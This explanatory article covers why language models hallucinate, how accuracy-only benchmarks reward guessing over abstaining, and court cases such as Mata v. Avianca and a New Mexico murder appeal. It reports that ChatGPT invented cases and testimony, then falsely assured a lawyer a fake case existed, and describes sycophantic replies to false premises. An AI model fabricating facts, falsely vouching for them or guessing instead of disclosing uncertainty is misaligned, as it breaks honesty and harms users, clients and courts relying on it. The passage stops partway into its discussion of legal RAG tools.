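# Hallucinations of language models in healthcare and legal advice, and the guardrails used against them

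## What hallucinations are and why language models produce them

A hallucination is a plausible statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the sources it should rely on. For example, a chatbot might cite a court decision that doesn't exist, or a program that summarises a doctor's appointment might add a symptom the patient never mentioned. Hallucinations have the same grammar and confident tone as correct statements, so they are hard to spot for a reader who doesn't already know the answer. They matter most in high-stakes settings, where acting on one wrong answer can seriously harm someone's health, rights or finances.

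### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text. To answer a question, it computes these probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, says the model "predicts plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts".

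Developers build such a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text of an enormous corpus, which stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff. This produces a base model. In post-training, developers train it to follow instructions and give helpful replies, typically by having people compare candidate replies and shifting the model toward the kind they prefer. The same guide describes a side effect called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Sycophancy is especially harmful when a question contains a false premise that a good answer would correct. For example, someone who asks how much of an antibiotic to take for a cold wrongly assumes that antibiotics work on colds, and a sycophantic reply gives a dose without correcting the mistake.

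### What counts as a hallucination

Hallucinating differs from lying, which means saying something one believes to be false in order to deceive. A hallucination requires neither that belief nor that intent, since a model produces a wrong birth date for an obscure person by the same procedure that produces the right one for a famous person. An outdated answer is also different from a hallucination, because it was true at the model's knowledge cutoff and has since stopped being true, as when a higher court overturns a precedent. It can harm a user who relies on it just as much, but it can be corrected with a newer document.

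It is less clear whether reasoning errors count as hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The question contained everything needed for the right answer, but the model combined it wrongly. Kalai and colleagues count this as a hallucination, and *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* also includes logical inconsistency in its definition. The narrower usage, which excludes reasoning errors, is more practical for a doctor or a lawyer, because looking up a source exposes an invented case but not a wrong calculation.

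An omission is something important that an answer or summary leaves out. A discharge letter that fails to mention a penicillin allergy may contain no false sentences, so a reviewer who checks only for false sentences will miss the omission.

Even in its narrow usage, the word "hallucination" covers two kinds of error. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, give both current definitions: content that is not factual, and content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to a source the user provided. A chatbot that gives the wrong maximum daily dose of a painkiller makes the first kind of error, as does a legal memo built on an appeal decision that does not exist. In other cases, the output is wrong because it does not match a document. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, an ongoing review of software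 that pulls figures out of medical studies, reports models that made up the number of participants in a trial. A legal example would be a lease summary that says the tenant may leave on sixty days' notice when the lease has no such clause.

Either fault can occur without the other. The invented participant number might happen to be correct, and a statute might give the tenant that right. A faithful summary of a mistaken medical record, meanwhile, repeats the mistake. Testing whether output is faithful to a document therefore doesn't establish whether it is true. Researchers often use the labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for hallucinations, but they define them inconsistently. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, call output extrinsic when it cannot be verified from the user's input, while Kalai and colleagues apply the word to output that contradicts the training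 data or external reality.

The same division applies to citations. In a reference failure, the cited source does not exist or the answer identifies it wrongly. In a content-grounding failure, the source exists but does not contain what the answer attributes to it. A reader can detect an invented case by searching for it, but must read the judgment to detect a misreported one.

Published hallucination rates also depend on whether they count claims or answers. The claim-level rate is the share of factual claims that are hallucinated, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one such claim. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being hallucinated and a typical answer makes twenty claims, about 33% of answers contain a hallucination. The same system could therefore be accurately reported as having a rate of 2% or 33%.

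The most common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents relevant to the question and the model answers from them. This gives the model newer and more specific material than its training text, but it still generates the answer token by token, and the answer can depart from the documents. A guardrail is a check outside the model's text generation that can block, correct or flag inputs or outputs, or pass them on to a person. One important kind is the grounding check, which tests whether the retrieved documents support each claim in an answer. The last check is often a human reader, but people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, which is called automation bias. The remaining option is abstention, in which the model declines to answer or replies that it does not know. Most of the theory of hallucination is about when a model should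 abstain and why it so seldom does.

### Writing a true answer is harder than recognising one

The most developed account of why models hallucinate comes from Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, three of whom worked at OpenAI. They released a first version in 2025 and published a revised one, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that pretraining creates statistical pressure toward false statements, and that these statements persist afterwards because of how the field grades models.

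Language models hallucinate partly because they repeat errors in their training text. The *Nature* analysis excludes this cause by assuming that the training text has no errors. The error rate under that assumption is therefore a minimum, and realistic data should raise it.

The central move is to compare writing with a simpler task. Take all the plausible responses and divide them into valid ones and errors. Now imagine a test with a long list of responses, half of them drawn from the (valid) training text and half picked at random from the errors, where the task is to mark each one as valid or not. Any language model can sit this test, because it assigns a probability to every response. Set a threshold at one divided by the number of possible errors, and count the model as marking "valid" whatever it gives a probability above that. Kalai and colleagues prove that

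error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the validity test − (number of valid responses ÷ number of errors) − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The factor of two comes from the false responses above the threshold, which the test wrongly marks as valid. Half of the test's weight is spread evenly over the errors, so each of these responses has a weight of one half divided by the number of errors. The model produces each one with a probability greater than one divided by the number of errors, which is more than twice its weight in the test.

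The test wrongly rejects true responses that fall below the threshold. The model gives each of them so little probability that together they make up very little of its output. But a calibrated model produces below-threshold text about as often as such text appears in the training data, so the rest of its below-threshold output must be false.

The argument therefore depends heavily on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. The δ in the bound is a weaker measure that checks calibration at only one threshold. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect it to be small in a base model: if scaling all the above-threshold probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, training is not yet complete. A base model that never wrote a falsehood would have to be poorly calibrated, and so would do badly at what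 pretraining optimises. Post-training removes this constraint. OpenAI's measurements on GPT-4, which the 2025 version reprints, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

The bound is informative only when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. It isn't informative for yes-or-no questions. The *Nature* article proves a separate bound for multiple-choice questions.

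### Facts that appear only once

Large language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that they can learn from enough text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model cannot work out a particular person's birthday if the training text never gives it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday in day-month format, with the instruction to answer only if it was known. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

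For facts of this kind, the *Nature* article estimates that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. The share of facts seen once indicates how much the training text missed. A model could memorise those facts and make its errors on others. Similarly, if a fifth of the fish netted in a lake belong to species caught only once, roughly one in five of the next fish should belong to a new species. Alan Turing devised this estimate of the "missing mass".

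The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that a model's output cannot depend on the answer to a question if that answer is random and absent from the training text. The true birthday might as well be drawn after training has ended. On such questions the validity test is a coin toss, with an expected error rate of one half, which the factor of two doubles to one.

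The guaranteed minimum error rate is the once-seen share minus δ and two corrections. One correction is 2 divided by the number of wrong answers per question, which for birthdays is about half a percentage point. The other, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, shrinks as the number of training examples N grows. Before subtracting δ, the 20% minimum in the birthday case is really about 18% with 100 million examples and only about 8% with one million, so "at least 20%" is approximately right only for very large training sets. The minimum could not be much higher, because the supplement describes a calibrated model that errs at almost exactly the once-seen rate. That model memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly among the possible answers on the rest, abstaining as often as the training text does.

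Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier form of this result, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and *Innovation* (2026) has since strengthened the conditions under which some hallucination must occur. Experiments are consistent with the theory, though the models tested are tiny by current standards. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple word-pair models on film facts and varied the share of facts that appeared once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then fine-tuned small neural models on invented biographies and deliberately made them less calibrated by repeating 5% of the examples many times. Hallucination fell by roughly 40% in one model, which fits the theory, but by only 8 to 10% in the GPT-2 models they tried, and repeating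 the examples at the wrong stage of training made those models worse.

The once-seen rule does not fully explain why models have been notorious for inventing references. Published works are mentioned repeatedly in reference lists and on web pages, so few of them should count as once-seen. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a different cause, that a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles. The same presumably applies to court decisions that later courts cite. If so, more training text alone would not stop models from inventing cases, but looking cases up in a database might.

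The rule also assumes that facts are arbitrary, so that nothing in the data makes one unseen statement more likely than another. But Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that known results in materials science and genomics make some untested candidates more plausible than others. They found that training sets with more once-seen facts led to more correct predictions of results the models could not have seen. In their account, discoveries and hallucinations both come from the same set of candidates beyond the training data. If each of those candidates has an even chance of being true, a model should produce one hallucination for every discovery. That rate may be acceptable in a laboratory that will test each candidate anyway, but it is too high for a patient's notes.

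### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

All of this concerns base models. Post-training is meant to correct their hallucinations but does so only partly, and the second half of the *Nature* argument is about why.

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the birthday example again, where a guess of 10 September has a 1-in-365 chance of being correct. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guessed would score about ten points and give about 3,640 false birthdays. It would still rank above a model that always abstained, which would give no false birthdays but score zero.

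Real models show the pattern. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues measured two OpenAI models:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini gave more than three and a half times as many false answers. When both models were told that only correct answers would earn credit and to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher, 21.8% to 20.2%. It had scored lower in the first run because it declined to answer more often, not because it knew less.

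"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also reviews ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 where a reply containing hallucinations could earn 5 or 6. This scoring gives models an incentive to guess, but nobody has traced a developer's training decisions back to a leaderboard, so it isn't known how much of the hallucination in any given product comes from that incentive. OpenAI's own summary concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

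### Pricing an error

The proposed repair is old, and students who have sat exams with negative marking will recognise it. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error cost L points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. That is better than zero only when p exceeds

t = L/(1 + L).

With no penalty for errors, the confidence threshold for answering is 0, so guessing always raises the expected score. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 3 raises it to 75%. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a correct answer earns, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Answering when 80% sure would lose one point on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), while answering when 95% sure would gain half a point. Someone who thinks a wrong drug dose is 99 times as bad as a right one is good should want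 the model to be 99% confident before it gives any dose.

Kalai and colleagues stress that the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. They add to the old idea of penalizing wrong answers by stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess only when guessing is harmless, and a test can measure whether it does.

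In February 2026 they tried this on four frontier models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, using the SimpleQA questions. Each model answered first without help and then with a simple consistency check, in which it produced two independent answers and was then given the question and both answers to judge whether they agreed. If they agreed, the first answer was kept. If not, the output became "I don't know". Where the stated penalty was zero, abstaining had no benefit, so the check returned the better of the two answers instead. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the check, followed by the score with it.

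| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

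The first column of scores shows plain accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. The difference between the first two columns gives the error rates, which also fall, from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5. A developer who measured only accuracy would reject a check that removed about two thirds of the false answers. Once the prompt stated the rule, the check raised every model's score at every penalty.

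At the higher penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have beaten them. A negative score means that more than one in four of the answers given was wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than one in ten at a penalty of 9. The prompts had stated the penalties in an equivalent form, as partial credit for abstaining. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

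SimpleQA consists of obscure trivia, so these figures do not carry over to questions about common drugs or leading cases, and newer models have since replaced all four. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylised and point out that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that gives the same wrong answer twice also passes the check, which is presumably where many of the remaining errors come from. Still, writing "answer only if you are sure" into the prompt helped somewhat but did not make these models reliable.

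### Whether hallucination is inevitable

OpenAI lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a common misconception, because a model can abstain. The 2025 version of the analysis supports this with the example of a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator. The program never hallucinates, because it answers only what is in the database or what the calculator can compute, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

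Xu and colleagues had announced a proof of the opposite. They treat a model as any computable function from questions to answers, and they define hallucination as any mismatch between the model's answers and a "ground truth" function that gives the single correct answer to every question. Their proof is a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models in some enumerable class and all possible questions. They then construct a ground truth that differs from the first model's answer on the first question, from the second model's answer on the second question, and so on, so every model in the list is wrong on at least one question. If the ground truth on each question instead differs from the answers of all the models listed so far, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

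The mathematics is sound, and it does not contradict the database example. Xu and colleagues prove that for any model there is some possible world in which it errs, but not that it errs in this one, about penicillin or contract law. They connect the formal result to practice by remarking that the formal world is part of the real one. That connection is weak, because the ground truth that causes the errors is constructed to defeat the models on the list. They do name some real tasks that defeat fast programs, such as certain logic puzzles whose difficulty explodes with size, but patients rarely ask about those. Their view of abstention is close to their opponents' view. They write that a model that never answers never hallucinates, while one that answers any question beyond its training data will be wrong in some formal world. The database program avoids such errors because it does not answer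 beyond its data.

Suzuki and colleagues point out that a model could fail on infinitely many questions that almost nobody ever asks, because an infinite set of questions can have a total probability arbitrarily close to zero. They prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, even where the diagonal argument holds. A real model's failures are then due to its data or its algorithm, not to computability. How much data would be enough is a separate question, and some facts, such as those covered by the once-seen rule, barely appear in any corpus.

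A system can trivially avoid errors by abstaining on every question, so Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how many questions a system can answer while never being wrong. In some formal domains there is a hard limit. No program can correctly answer "yes" for every provable statement of ordinary arithmetic and "no" for every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the rest. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a related theorem by Bastounis and colleagues, which shows that a system that reasons consistently and always answers must hallucinate on some problems, including some in basic arithmetic. Building in an "I don't know" response avoids this. These are worst-case results about mathematics, and neither yields an error rate for a chatbot. They do clarify that the disagreement is better framed as how much a system can answer without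 hallucinating, since a hospital could already have a system that never hallucinates if it accepted one that answered almost nothing.

Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody should let language models make safety-critical decisions automatically without guardrails, external knowledge or human control. They present this as a direct corollary of their theorem, but it does not follow, because the theorem contains no error rates and so cannot show that a risk is too high. The SimpleQA experiment supports the conclusion better. Four leading models were told the penalty for an error in the prompt, yet still answered too often to outscore a program that never answered.

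## Invented cases in court filings

Some of the best-documented hallucinations are in court filings, because the opposing side has a reason to look up every citation and judges often explain in writing what they found. A lawyer's written argument, called a brief, relies on earlier decisions and identifies each by the parties' names and its place in a published series. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means volume 925, page 1339 of the Federal Reporter's third series. A language model can easily produce a citation in this format even if the decision doesn't exist.

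### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim because it came too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year time limit.

Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases. He tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit. ChatGPT's answer supported this position but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases. Each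 request presupposed that such decisions existed, and Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style but had not opened any of the cases. They filed it on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and they named seven. Castel also searched for them and failed to find them, and in April he ordered LoDuca to file copies.

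On 25 April LoDuca filed excerpts of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The best known, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", includes the names of real judges. It starts as a claim over one man's death, turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and stops without a conclusion. Its docket number and Federal Reporter citation belong to other cases. Another opinion confuses the District of Columbia with Washington state and cites itself as precedent.

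"Varghese" also contains both kinds of citation error. It cites several decisions that do not exist (a reference failure) and misattributes a passage to *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a real Supreme Court decision (a content-grounding failure).

Schwartz admitted on 25 May that the cases came from ChatGPT, three weeks after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. On 22 June Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge named as the author of an invented opinion. Castel had no objection to lawyers using a reliable AI tool. He found bad faith largely in how the two men behaved after others had questioned the cases. To get more time, LoDuca had falsely told the court that he was on holiday, and Schwartz had not disclosed that he had failed to find "Varghese". Castel wrote that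 "the record now would look quite different" if they had admitted what they had done in March or April.

The fake cases also spread further. The lawyers' defence counsel accidentally listed three of them as authorities in the first version of a brief, then caught the mistake. Castel attached "Varghese" to his ruling as an exhibit. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the research services Westlaw and Lexis initially loaded the fake opinion's full text with working links. Both replaced the text with an image within days.

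### Asking the chatbot whether its cases were real

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was a real case and whether the others were fake. It replied that "Varghese" "does indeed exist" and that the cases were available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. His affidavit in May suggested that he had relied on this assurance before submitting the cases. In June he said that he had asked only after the judge's order of 4 May, when he already suspected that the cases were not real. Castel treated this inconsistency as further evidence of bad faith.

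A check is useful only if it is likely to give a different result when the first answer is wrong. Whenever the lawyer asked, ChatGPT's reply was not an independent check, because ChatGPT produced it in the same way as the cases and had already generated "Varghese" in detail.

Schwartz had a much better check available, since he knew of free websites that display a decision when someone enters its citation. He testified that he had looked for "Varghese" and could not find it. The case did not exist, but he supposed that it might be unpublished or hard to access, because he did not believe that ChatGPT could invent one.

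AFP's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a similar mistake by a Louisiana lawyer three years later. He used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write a brief, and a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of the motion.

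### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher who teaches in Paris, keeps the most widely cited list of such cases. It has grown quickly:

| Date | Decisions listed | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 712 | not given |
| Late January 2026 | 912 | not given |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | not given |
| Mid-June 2026 | 1,600 | 1,116 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 1,492 |

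Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives the December figure and adds that courts wrote about 90% of those decisions in 2025. The October figure comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Between those two dates the list grew by a little over five decisions a day. Charlotin had been adding two or three a day in September 2025 and five or six by that December, so the pace rose most sharply in 2025 and has been roughly steady since. He told Bloomberg Government that "it's really starting to feel a bit too much", so the levelling off may partly reflect how much one person can process.

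Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. An entry doesn't necessarily mean that the court imposed a sanction, as many courts only issued a warning.

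The database cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. If such filings became ten times as common, the rate of detected errors would halve even though five times as many cases were listed.

The list is also incomplete. A false citation is left out if nobody notices it, the lawyer withdraws it before the judge comments, or the judge ignores it. At the start of June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases. That week, UNC Law Library found 889 decisions with a hallucination warning on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. The three counts may use different definitions of a case, but the gaps suggest that even the errors courts have written about are hard to count.

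### Who makes the errors, and what kind

Vaquill sorted the 1,492 American entries on 12 October 2026 and found that 885 (59%) involved self-represented litigants and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Most of the rest concern judges, experts or prosecutors. Self-represented litigants often have no colleague to check their work and no subscription to a legal database. They may also benefit most from a chatbot's help, and Charlotin thinks AI improves access to justice despite the errors.

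The number of entries involving lawyers is rising, though. Vaquill counted 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to early October. In most of them, the court did not establish which tool the lawyer had used. ChatGPT is the tool named most often, but research products sold to lawyers also appear.

Charlotin described three main types of error to Michigan Public (2025): invented cases, false quotations from real cases, and real cases that do not support the argument, which are harder to spot. No breakdown by type exists for the whole of Charlotin's database, but in a copy from January 2026, 47 of the 50 newest entries involved an invented case, 17 misrepresented real material and 10 contained a false quotation. The categories overlap because one brief can contain all three. Courts responded with a warning in 21 of the 50 entries.

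These figures probably overstate the share of invented cases, because content-grounding failures are more likely to go unnoticed, and an overworked judge may attribute them to ordinary poor legal work.

### The New Mexico murder appeal

The false material in *State v. Sandoval* included evidence as well as law. Oscar Renee Sandoval was appealing against his 2025 conviction for murdering the mother of his children, for which he is serving a life sentence. An appeal brief has to summarise the trial testimony accurately. Sandoval's lawyer, Stephen Aarons, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that Aarons presumed the chatbot would produce "a bulletproof summary".

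The brief that Sandoval's lawyer filed with the New Mexico Supreme Court contained testimony from four people who did not exist: Officer Michelle Amarillo, Officer Sanchez, Manal Al-Jibury and Teresa Marquez. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) details the court's order. The brief also attributed false testimony to three other people. According to the brief, one said that Sandoval had threatened him, another described threats against her husband, and the third described the shooter's clothing. The brief also misrepresented two of the court's earlier decisions. Some of the false testimony could have hurt Sandoval, because his own lawyer was telling the court that he had threatened a witness.

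Retrieving documents would not have been enough to prevent this, because Aarons had already given the model the transcript and the summary still misrepresented it. Looking up the legal citations would not have exposed the invented witnesses either. Someone had to compare the brief with the transcript, and Aarons admitted at the hearing that he had not. "That's where my error was", he said, according to Olaque (2026), in *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court*.

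On 9 September 2026 the court held Aarons in contempt and ordered him to pay $5,000. It also referred him to the state's disciplinary board and barred him from appearing before the court until any disciplinary proceedings end. All five justices agreed that he had shown "a lack of remorse and a lack of concern for his client". Aarons had not told Sandoval about the false statements or the proceedings against him. He told Scarcella that he was remorseful and had made an honest mistake.

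Sandoval's appeal is continuing despite the brief. The court struck out everything the two sides had filed, appointed the public defender's office to represent him and ordered new briefs. It expects to hear the case in its 2026–2027 term. His first brief was useless to him and has so far delayed his appeal.

In a Georgia murder case, a prosecutor filed a brief that cited non-existent cases and others that did not support her argument. The trial court used the brief, including its errors, in denying the convicted defendant, Hannah Payne, a new trial. Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order, sent the case back, and suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months.

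### The duty to verify

Lawyers had a duty to check their filings long before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a document certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Castel held that an invented opinion is not existing law. The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who keeps defending a claim after learning that it is baseless breaks the rule again. A firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. The rule also applies to people who represent themselves.

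The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' professional duties to generative AI, as guidance that does not bind courts. According to Vaquill, the opinion makes the necessary level of checking depend on "the GAI tool and the specific task" and requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI use. A flexible standard makes sense for a summary of background reading, but there is much less room for judgment about whether a case cited in a brief exists.

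Some courts have added requirements. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require verification in filings that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a rule on certifying AI use but declined to adopt one. The argument against such a rule is that it largely repeats what Rule 11 already requires, but a certificate makes lawyers consider the accuracy of their citations when they file, which a general duty they haven't read does not.

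Penalties for breaking these duties vary widely. In January 2026 a federal judge in California refused to sanction a lawyer for citing a non-existent case because the lawyer had relied on Bloomberg Law, a professional research service, and the mistake was inadvertent. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided on 3 June 2026, the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also required their firm to certify its filings for two years.

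Five days later a federal judge in Mississippi disqualified the lawyers on both sides of a dispute over legal fees because both sides had filed briefs with AI errors, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*. The judge fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 and barred two of them from her district for two years, AFP reports. In Vaquill's count of American lawyers' cases, the median sum is $3,000 and the largest is $110,204.38, from an Oregon case called *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These sums can include the other side's legal fees.

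Some of this variation comes from how lawyers react when their fake cases are discovered. In *Couvrette* the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supported, which the judge called a cover-up. The Ninth Circuit wrote that the lawyers in *Lnu* might have received lesser sanctions if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first corrected the brief. The Fifth Circuit said much the same in *Fletcher v. Experian*, where it imposed a $2,500 penalty in February 2026.

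### Why the errors continue

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) says he was naive to expect in 2023 that the publicity about Schwartz would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake. At the New Mexico hearing, a justice asked Aarons whether he ever watched the news.

Ignorance is still part of the explanation. Judge Scott Schlegel, who serves on the American Bar Association's AI task force, told AFP that too many lawyers do not understand the technology's limits. Charlotin's data suggest that time pressure also plays a part. Charlotin adds that legal citations are easy to imitate because they always follow the same format, and that no lawyer knows every past case. An invented citation therefore looks just like a real one the reader hasn't seen.

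The penalties may also be too small or too rare to change behaviour. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, which include only cases where a court noticed the problem, 158 show a dollar amount above $1 and 116 record a professional sanction. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers to pay attention. Professional discipline does not apply to the majority who represent themselves, and many of them have probably never heard of *Mata*.

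Invented cases can also get through when several people split the work. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than twenty-five years, and Schwartz trusted ChatGPT, so the signature on the brief did not guarantee its accuracy as it was meant to. The Mississippi judge criticised local lawyers for acting as a "rubberstamp" for colleagues from elsewhere. In another New Mexico case, summarised by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the court fined a lawyer $3,000 after she had failed at least three times to review her citations. It said that her failure was not the use of AI but "one of delegation, diligence, and response".

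The continuing cases show that the threat of sanctions doesn't reliably get people to check the decisions they cite. But lawyers' use of AI has presumably grown since 2023, and there might have been many more false citations without sanctions.

The usual reply to these excuses is that checking a citation is easy. "Just do your job and read the cases", Schlegel told AFP. Entering a citation into a free website takes seconds and requires no legal judgment. The Federal Reporter citation given for "Varghese" leads to *J.D. v. Azar*, a case from a different court. Charlotin has built a tool that runs the same search on every citation in a brief, though he warns that it can make mistakes too.

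This reply is convincing for invented cases, which make up most of the errors that courts describe. A lawyer too busy to look up a citation can leave it out. False quotations are almost as easy to catch, because a text search of the real opinion shows whether the words are there. A misdescribed ruling takes longer to catch, because someone has to read it and understand how it bears on the argument. Aarons's four witnesses had no citation to look up, and finding them would have meant checking his summary against the trial transcript he had already given to ChatGPT.

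## Legal research tools that retrieve real documents

Software can look up a case before citing it. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, dominate American legal research, and in late 2023 both released chatbots that search the company's own legal documents and write an answer from what they find. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large test of such products, which found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions.

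### From question to cited answer

A legal RAG system starts with a collection of judgments, statutes and commentary, usually split into passages. When a lawyer types a question, a program called a retriever scores and ranks the passages. BM25, a long-established scoring formula, gives higher scores to passages that contain the question's words, and counts rare words more than common ones. Newer retrievers instead compare meanings by converting the question and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then adds the top-ranked passages to the model's prompt along with the question. The model writes an answer from them, and the system adds citations that link to the documents.

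Magesh and colleagues compare RAG to an open-book exam. A model working alone may guess the year of an obscure decision, but a RAG system can look up the record and put the date in the prompt. The links also prevent most reference failures, since each must lead to a real document. They don't prevent content-grounding failures, because an answer can still misdescribe the judgment it links to.

### Where the process fails

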